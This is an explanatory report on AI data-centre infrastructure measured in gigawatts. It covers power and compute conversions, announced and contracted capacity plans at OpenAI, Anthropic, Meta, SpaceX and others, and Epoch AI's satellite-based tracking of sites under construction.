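# Gigawatt-scale AI infrastructure plans: are tens of gigawatts of computing realistic?

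## What does a gigawatt of AI computing mean?

Gigawatt-scale artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure consists of data centres, or fleets of them, that need at least one gigawatt (GW) of electric power to train and run AI models. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide that the nonprofit research institute published in November 2025, forecast that the world's first gigawatt-scale AI data centre would arrive in early 2026. Several companies plan to run tens of gigawatts each, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed adding one gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

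### Why companies count in gigawatts

The same number of chips can provide very different amounts of computing, depending on the model. AI developers rely mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main supplier, but Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. On paper, a GB200 GPU, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does about two and a half times as many operations per second as the older H100.

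Product names also cause confusion about how many GPUs are in use. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 "Grace Blackwell NVLink72", the name of a rack that holds 72 GPUs. The Vietnamese news report Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* took him to mean 100,000 whole systems, though OpenAI had spoken only of more than 100,000 GPUs. The report's reading is mistaken because a rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 racks would need 14 GW before cooling, and no site comes near that.

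The supply of electricity also limits where a large site can go. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. Chip deals are now measured in gigawatts too. OpenAI's partnership with Nvidia is for 10 GW of systems, which allows for several generations of chip. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026) reported that the company's computing grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion.

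### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. If it draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours), it uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

In practice, data centres draw much less power on average than they could. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, would use 565 TWh in 2026. Divided by 8,760 hours, that is an average draw of about 64 GW. In the same release, Gartner put worldwide data-centre power demand for 2026 at 132 GW, but did not define that figure. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) treated it as peak capacity. If that is right, data centres would draw on average about half of what they could.

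AI sites probably use more of their capacity than that. Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that they consume 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a finished gigawatt of AI capacity uses between 5 and 7 TWh a year.

Capacity can mean IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, or facility power, the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Operators usually quote an annual average, which was 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025. Sizing a site requires the ratio at full load on a hot summer day, when cooling demand is highest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this peak PUE and assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google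 and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence about the site. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a 1 GW facility has only about 710 megawatts (MW) for its computers, and 1 GW of computers needs a 1.4 GW supply.

Companies do not always specify which measure they mean. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 GW refers to IT power, partly because the other reading would imply that the company has surprisingly few chips.

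Not all IT power reaches the GPUs. Epoch AI calculated that in a site full of GB200 servers with a peak PUE of 1.4, running at full load, the GPUs take about 41 of every 100 watts entering the site. Other parts of the same servers, such as ordinary processors and storage, take 22, and the switches and management machines that tie the servers together take 9. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the remaining 28 or so. Each watt at a GPU therefore requires 2.44 watts at the site's supply (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4). These figures come from reference designs, and cooling in particular varies because air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ twofold in efficiency.

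### What the power is for

Training is the computation through which a model learns patterns from a vast body of data. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent training runs for the most advanced models at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Before such a run, developers put substantial resources into smaller trial runs, tests of new ideas, artificial training data, and models that are never released. Running a finished model to answer users or do work is called inference.

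Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs, which produce the named models, took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12% and 23%. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation.

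The split between research and customers varies by company. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put a much larger share into research. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. A company that gains a gigawatt therefore gains much less than a gigawatt for its next training run. These figures are averages over months, however, and a developer can still use a whole site for one run for a limited time.

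### From gigawatts to computation

Suppose a developer does that with a facility of about 1.2 GW, roughly the size of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it has about 860 MW of IT power. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their combined speed. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Abilene had 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. At that density, the 1.2 GW facility would hold about one million H100-equivalents.

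The H100's rated speed is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a real run never keep up their rated speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so the calculation needs a utilisation rate, here 40%:

1,000,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8,640,000 s × 0.40 ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

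The result, roughly 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depends on that 40%, which is on the generous side. For pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from the bulk of its data, Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. That range would give 2.6 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They assumed even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve the rated speed, and therefore the total.

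Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hypothetical run is 14 times as large, and the same facility could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. GPT-6 Astra is probably a better comparison, though a harder one. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that training took 90 to 120 days on 100,000 GPUs at Abilene. If those were GB200s running at the same 40%, the run used between 1.6 and 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of what the full 1.2 GW could do in the same time, and would have needed only about 0.3 GW of facility power.

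Huang also announced that 400,000 Nvidia GPUs would soon come into operation. Infobae estimated that they would need 1.2 GW, based on the power of a GB200 rack and an overhead factor of 1.5. Since 400,000 GB200s are equivalent to about a million H100s, this separate estimate agrees with the Abilene figure.

Newer chips change the answer a great deal. The table applies per-chip values from Epoch AI's documentation to the same 1.2 GW facility, again assuming 100 days at 40% utilisation. Trainium2 is an Amazon chip.

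| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 | 7.1 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts a Blackwell site in Memphis at 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to the figure in the GB200 row. An Amazon site in Indiana has more power but only 818,000 H100-equivalents.

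Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If that continues, a gigawatt of new chips installed three years from now will provide about 2.7 times as much computing as a gigawatt of new chips installed today. This may understate the gain for inference, because H100-equivalents count only rated 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing had grown 2.6-fold.

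### Announced, contracted, under construction, operating

A gigawatt of AI computing can be announced, contracted, under construction or operating. Announced capacity is what a company has said it intends to build. Contracted capacity has signed agreements for power, chips or buildings. Capacity is under construction once work on the site has begun, and operating once the installed equipment can draw the power. A successful project passes through all four stages, so the same gigawatt can appear in an announcement, a supply contract and a satellite image, and adding those figures together counts it three times. For example, OpenAI's 10 GW of Nvidia systems must sit in buildings that another of its plans may already include.

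A company can secure computing capacity years before that capacity is running, so two very different figures for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, can both be right. In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. That same month, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation, at Abilene, with six more US sites under construction and a projected total of over 9 GW by 2029.

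### One site, one company or the world

"Tens of gigawatts" is a different claim depending on whose gigawatts they are.

No 10 GW site exists or is under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest operating site at about 1.04 GW of IT power and the largest planned one at about 2.26 GW, with completion in 2028. A 10 GW site would need more power than the largest US power plant can generate (around 7 GW) and nearly as much as New York City uses at its peak (11 GW). Developers may never need a site that large because, as Ostrovsky points out, they could connect several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train one model across them.

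For one company, tens of gigawatts means computing capacity spread across many sites, often with several landlords. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, almost all of it rented. Epoch AI estimates that this amounted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Reaching even 10 GW would take about five times as much capacity. Companies usually state their plans as company-wide totals like these, which are also the gigawatt figures most open to dispute.

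The world already has tens of gigawatts of AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak of 31 GW. The estimate covers whole facilities, including cooling, with every chip at full load, so actual consumption was lower. It is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 1.9 GW, which probably excludes cooling. Measured by computing capacity rather than power, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

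The United States uses roughly 500 GW of electricity on average, and its power plants could in principle produce 1,251 GW, a figure OpenAI (2025) cited in its proposals for US infrastructure. Altman's gigawatt a week would come to 52 GW a year, which at full load is about a tenth of average American consumption.

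## What have the companies said they will build?

### A gigawatt a week

Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of September 2025, that OpenAI wanted to create "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He said this would take years but set no deadline, and he did not specify how much of the output OpenAI would use.

Altman gave several reasons. OpenAI expected the use of AI to keep growing very fast, and it needed computing to serve users and train better models. He thought that access to AI would drive the economy and might eventually count as a human right. He suggested that with 10 GW, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a company short of computing would have to choose between them. He offered no calculation for either example. He wanted to build much of the infrastructure in the United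 States because other countries were adding chip factories and power plants much faster. He also expected more computing to bring more revenue.

Altman conceded that the project would be extremely difficult and would require new methods in chips, power, construction and robotics. At a gigawatt a week, the factory would produce as much capacity in two weeks as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. He has not dropped the idea, and said on a podcast in October 2026 that self-replicating data centres, built by AI-controlled robots, were within reach, according to the Russian-language report *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026).

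### OpenAI's targets for 2030 and 2033

According to press reports of an internal memo, Altman gave OpenAI's staff a target of 250 GW by 2033. That is half of the current average electricity demand of the United States.

OpenAI gave investors a much smaller number in an April 2026 memo reported by Quartz. It expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 GW by 2030. Thirty gigawatts would still match the whole world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The memo was meant to show that OpenAI was ahead of its rival Anthropic, so the company had a reason to be optimistic about its growth.

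Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Altman had already given the 30 GW figure, saying OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion to develop that capacity. By February 2026 the company planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, and by July it had raised that to about $750 billion. The gigawatt target stayed the same while the budget roughly halved, though part of the $1.4 trillion may fall after 2030.

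### Stargate

OpenAI set Stargate's 10 GW goal in January 2025. Altman first planned the programme as a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. The venture was to invest up to $500 billion over four years. It struggled to get started, according to Mint, and OpenAI instead rented capacity from cloud companies under separate contracts.

The planned total still rose from nothing to more than 8 GW in under a year, according to *一家公司用掉全美6%電力？* from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. A 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle took it past 5 GW in mid-2025, and further sites in Texas, New Mexico and Michigan followed. The Michigan campus alone is to exceed 1 GW, with construction due to start in early 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). Most of the 8 GW was not yet usable, according to 鉅亨網.

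OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed 10 GW. It reported adding more than 3 GW in the preceding 90 days, far too quickly to have built them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* explained that these gigawatts were contracts, 2 GW of them with Amazon. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle cover 6 GW, most of which was still under development in July 2026.

By April 2026 OpenAI had also decided against an expansion in Texas, paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs, and dropped a site in Norway. The British and Norwegian projects never counted towards the American goal, but they show that announced capacity may not be built.

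### Georgia and Ohio

Two large projects followed in the summer of 2026. The smaller is Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, the first site where OpenAI is the lead designer and developer. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a contract for 3.2 GW, which the utility Georgia Power will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. If 3.2 GW is the supply to the whole site, a peak PUE between 1.4 and 1.2 would leave about 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power. In July, OpenAI owned the land but was still choosing a partner to build and operate the site.

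The larger project, PORTS-Pike, is on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In August OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of IT power there. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will supply all the AI computing hardware and back part of the financing. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028, largely through existing power lines, and construction is due to continue until 2032.

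News reports give both 8 GW and 10 GW for the campus OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy. The 8 GW figure is IT power, while the 10 GW figure, used in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), refers to the new energy infrastructure. Their ratio, 1.25, is a plausible peak PUE (total facility power divided by IT power).

Everything after the first 800 MW depends on power plants and transmission lines that do not exist yet. The developers want 9.2 GW of gas generation, but Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) found only about 2 GW of it in the permitting process. OpenAI also made the project subject to environmental reviews and financing, among other conditions, and will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available. The lease is a firmer plan than a target in a blog post, but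 it does not guarantee that 8 GW will be built.

If the Ohio lease was not already part of April's count, the two projects bring OpenAI's secured US capacity to more than 21 GW. This total mixes IT power with power for whole sites. It also includes capacity in Georgia and Ohio that will arrive in 2031 and 2032, too late for the 2030 target. Even if all of it were ready by 2030, OpenAI would need about 9 GW more to reach 30 GW. Some of that could come from Microsoft. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend a further $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing, without giving a timeline.

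### The 10 GW agreement with Nvidia

OpenAI's best-known chip deal changed form after its announcement. In September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) published a letter of intent, which is a statement of what two companies hope to agree on. Under it, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, using Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell.

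Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies had still not completed a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Huang said the $100 billion had never been a commitment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). A month later, he said an investment of that size was "probably not in the cards". Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) linked the remark to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public.

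The investment shrank to about $30 billion, but the planned amount of hardware grew. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, published in February 2026, mentions 3 GW of capacity for inference and 2 GW for training on Vera Rubin systems. In August, NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW of Nvidia computing through 2030. Since that figure includes planned commitments, some of the 12 GW may not be under contract.

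Much of it also overlaps with the Ohio project, where Nvidia is financially backing the first 4.25 GW and has an option to back the remaining 3.75 GW. According to DataCenterNews, taking up that option would raise the 12 GW to about 16 GW. The 12 GW must therefore already include the first 4.25 GW, which leaves less than 8 GW of Nvidia systems for all of OpenAI's other sites.

OpenAI is also buying from Nvidia's competitors. In November 2026 it agreed to take 457 MW of computing over six years from the cloud company TensorWave, which will use AMD chips to supply it (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The same month Altman warned that several chipmakers were planning on orders from the same few customers, and that those orders might not justify all their expansion plans (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*).

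### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has not published a gigawatt target. Its investor prospectus describes a mixture of chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but, as Tom's Hardware noted, gives no figures in gigawatts. In late 2026, two people with knowledge of its plans told reporters that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW that year and aimed to double that in 2027, according to a report carried by the Indian Express. Their account is consistent with OpenAI's April memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW in 2025 and at 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027.

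One of Anthropic's largest agreements, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, is for about 3.5 GW starting in 2027. Anthropic also began considering sites of 200 MW because they were quicker to obtain, and later became open to sites of 50 MW. A company can therefore pursue several gigawatts without a gigawatt-scale site.

Meta's target is larger and less precise. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said Meta plans to build "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The most specific part of the plan is Hyperion, a Louisiana campus designed for 5 GW, with a first phase of 2 GW due by 2030. Even if "tens of gigawatts" means only 20 GW, at least three-quarters of it would have to come from other sites.

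SpaceX, which now includes xAI, reports its capacity as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one draws. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, puts that capacity at 1.4 GW in June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, and outlines a path to 10 GW around Memphis. In September 2026, Musk wrote that as many as 660,000 more GB300s, an updated version of the GB200, could be running by late December. If each draws 2.09 kilowatts, as a GB200 does, they would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, as much as the company's June total.

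SpaceX rents part of this capacity to its competitors. Anthropic has leased all of Colossus 1, the older, more than 300 MW site in Memphis, and Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs. The same megawatts can therefore be counted in both SpaceX's total and Anthropic's.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

The big cloud companies build for their customers as well as themselves, and their plans are easier to see in individual sites and orders than in company-wide targets. For example, Google has agreed to supply Anthropic. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is due in May 2028 and would have 2.26 GW of IT power.

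Amazon will add two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Beats Expectations On All Q2 Metrics*. If each drew as much power as a GB200, they would need about 4.2 GW of IT power, and newer chips generally draw more. The order does not include Amazon's own Trainium chips, which OpenAI's 2 GW contract is based on.

### The Gulf and China

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and several partners planned to build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and to open its first 200 MW in 2026. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, said in 2025 that it was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030.

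Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese internet and cloud company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that its data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. This growth, about 26% a year, covers ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

The table lists the main plans that have a figure in gigawatts. Several overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total.

| Company | Figure | Date stated | Deadline | Stage |
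|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 GW of new capacity a week | September 2025 | None | Announced |
| OpenAI | 250 GW | 2025 | 2033 | Internal target, from press reports |
| OpenAI | 30 GW | April 2026 | 2030 | Target given to investors |
| OpenAI (Stargate, US) | 10 GW | January 2025 | 2029 | Contracted by April 2026 |
| OpenAI (Georgia) | 3.2 GW of supply | July 2026 | 2028–2032 | Power contracted |
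| OpenAI (Ohio) | About 8 GW of IT power | August 2026 | 0.8 GW in 2028, the rest by 2032 | Contracted, with conditions |
| Anthropic | Over 7 GW | Late 2026 | 2027 | Target, from unnamed sources |
| Meta | "Tens of gigawatts" | By 2026 | 2030 | Announced |
| SpaceX | 10 GW | October 2026 | None | Path outlined by Heffernan |
| Microsoft (Wisconsin) | 2.26 GW of IT power | By October 2026 | May 2028 | Under construction |
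| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 5 GW | May 2025 | 0.2 GW in 2026 | Announced |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 1.9 GW | 2025 | 2030 | Announced |

### How fast capacity would have to grow

To grow from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW five years later, OpenAI would have to multiply its capacity by about 1.7 every year ((30 ÷ 1.9)^(1/5)). Going from about 2 GW to 250 GW in eight years requires a yearly factor of about 1.8. To go from 1.4 GW to 7 GW in two years, Anthropic would have to multiply its capacity by about 2.2 a year.

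OpenAI would have to add about 13 GW in 2030 alone to reach 30 GW that year at a constant yearly growth rate. To reach 250 GW in 2033 the same way, it would have to add about 113 GW that year, or more than two gigawatts a week. OpenAI's capacity grew at a faster rate than this in 2024 and 2025, but it added only 1.3 GW when it tripled in 2025.

The two OpenAI targets also imply different growth rates. Growing at a steady rate towards 250 GW would give the company about 41 GW at the end of 2030, well above the 30 GW in the investor memo. If OpenAI had only 30 GW by then, it would have to double its capacity every year to reach 250 GW in 2033.

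Building a gigawatt a week would add a constant 52 GW a year, so the percentage growth would fall as the total rose. At that rate, a factory would take almost five years to go from 2 GW to 250 GW. To meet the 2033 target with no other additions, it would have to be running at full speed by early 2029, when the Ohio campus is due to have only about its first 800 MW.

The investor memo's forecast of more than 10 GW within a year will be the first that can be checked. To meet it, OpenAI would have to multiply its capacity at least fivefold between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2027. If it does, tripling that capacity by the end of 2030 would be enough to reach 30 GW.

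## How much has been built, and how much of the rest will be?

To check a forecast such as OpenAI's 10 GW by the spring of 2027, outsiders need to know how much capacity is already running. Companies often announce a site's final size without saying when each part will open, so much of the public evidence on individual sites comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

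From above, an AI data centre can look like a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for three things that a warehouse does not have together: large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images, with pixels covering 30 centimetres or less, show the individual fans on the cooling units.

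Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI's researchers estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

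The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

If the researchers know which chips a site has, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and add 14% for the rest of the computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom publish the numbers it needs. Air-pollution permits provide another check because they list a site's backup diesel generators. Many operators install enough generators to power the whole site, though the largest AI sites increasingly have fewer. Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene put the facility power of each building between 139 and 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW, or about 1.2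 GW for all eight buildings.

Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 1,000 MW probably means between 700 and 1,400 MW. Some errors are larger. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to reproduce.

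Epoch AI's database includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. It concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch often cannot tell how much of a site each tenant uses, even when it knows the site's size, so its data are better for checking individual buildings than a company's total capacity.

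### What is running now

On 6 November 2026, the largest operating site was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and Abilene at 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was fourth at 676 MW, and a Microsoft site near Atlanta was fifth at 636 MW. The differences at the top are smaller than the error range, so the order is uncertain.

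The largest sites under construction will be about twice as big:

| Site | Projected IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

The figure for Hyperion here is lower than the 5 GW Meta designed it for, probably because Epoch AI rarely projects more than two or three years ahead. Together, the five sites would have 9.1 GW of IT power, less than OpenAI alone expects to have by the spring of 2027.

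The world total is less certain. Epoch AI estimated 30 GW for the end of 2025 by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 for overhead. By late November 2026, the 99 sites in its database had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. If those sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing, the world has roughly 44 GW of facility power for AI. The confidence interval for that share gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. The true figure may be above 44 GW, because the database over-represents newer sites, and older chips need more power for the same computing.

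The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and studies the industry, has a much lower estimate of AI's power consumption. In 2025 it projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW of IT load by the end of that year. Epoch AI's 30 GW corresponds to about 21 GW of IT power, or a draw of 13 to 17 GW at 60–80% use. Uptime started from Nvidia's shipments and counted only generative AI, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how heavily the chips are used.

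### How fast capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power at the largest site grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold. The ratio of computing to power has therefore grown about 43% a year, close to the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

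If the power record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's current level, the largest site would have more than 4 GW of IT power by May 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date has 2.26 GW. A developer that broke ground in early 2027 and built very quickly could still beat that, but otherwise the trend will slow.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) also tracks AI sites by satellite, and counted 93 large, purpose-built ones in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, and will reach about 50 GW once they are complete. The IEA calls the 17 GW "inferred potential capacity", according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), so actual use may be lower. The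 total is close to Epoch AI's for 99 sites, although the two lists are unlikely to match exactly.

The IEA's growth rate for the capacity of such sites, a more than eightfold rise in the two years to September, is harder to accept than its total. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that this capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. Both figures can be right only if capacity more than doubled again over the summer, or if the agency changed which sites it counts or how it measures them.

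### How long construction takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that projects take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the first visible clearing of land to a facility that can draw 1 GW in total. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment has not arrived.

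In that same article, from November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. A year later none of them had clearly done so on time:

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Well below 1 GW in early April, above it by November |
| Microsoft, near Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.76 GW in late November |
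| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1.15 GW by 1 November |

The date for New Carlisle comes from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. The November figures for the other sites are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power multiplied by its usual peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for Abilene. Epoch AI counted about half as much computing capacity at Colossus 2 in April as in early November.

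Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a correction to Epoch AI's count. Its *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 an industry expert told Epoch AI that several of the buildings it had counted did not hold AI chips. Epoch AI also made the forecasts itself, based on permits and visible progress, and some of the companies may have planned for later dates. Even so, the record suggests that a forecast made less than a year ahead, for a site already under construction, can easily be several months too early.

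### Stargate, site by site

Of the more than 9 GW planned for Stargate's seven main US sites, only 0.3 GW, at Abilene, was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI had published a figure of 0.6 GW six days earlier, believing that four of the eight buildings were running. It corrected the figure after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power, or about two buildings, was in operation. Satellite images can overstate operating capacity because a building can look finished from above before its computers are running.

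| Site | Planned facility power | April 2026 | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW operating | 824 MW of IT power operating (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roofing the first building | First capacity projected for January 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Laying foundations | Under construction (September) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Framing and roofing the first building | No operating capacity in June data |
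| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Laying foundations | No operating capacity in June data |
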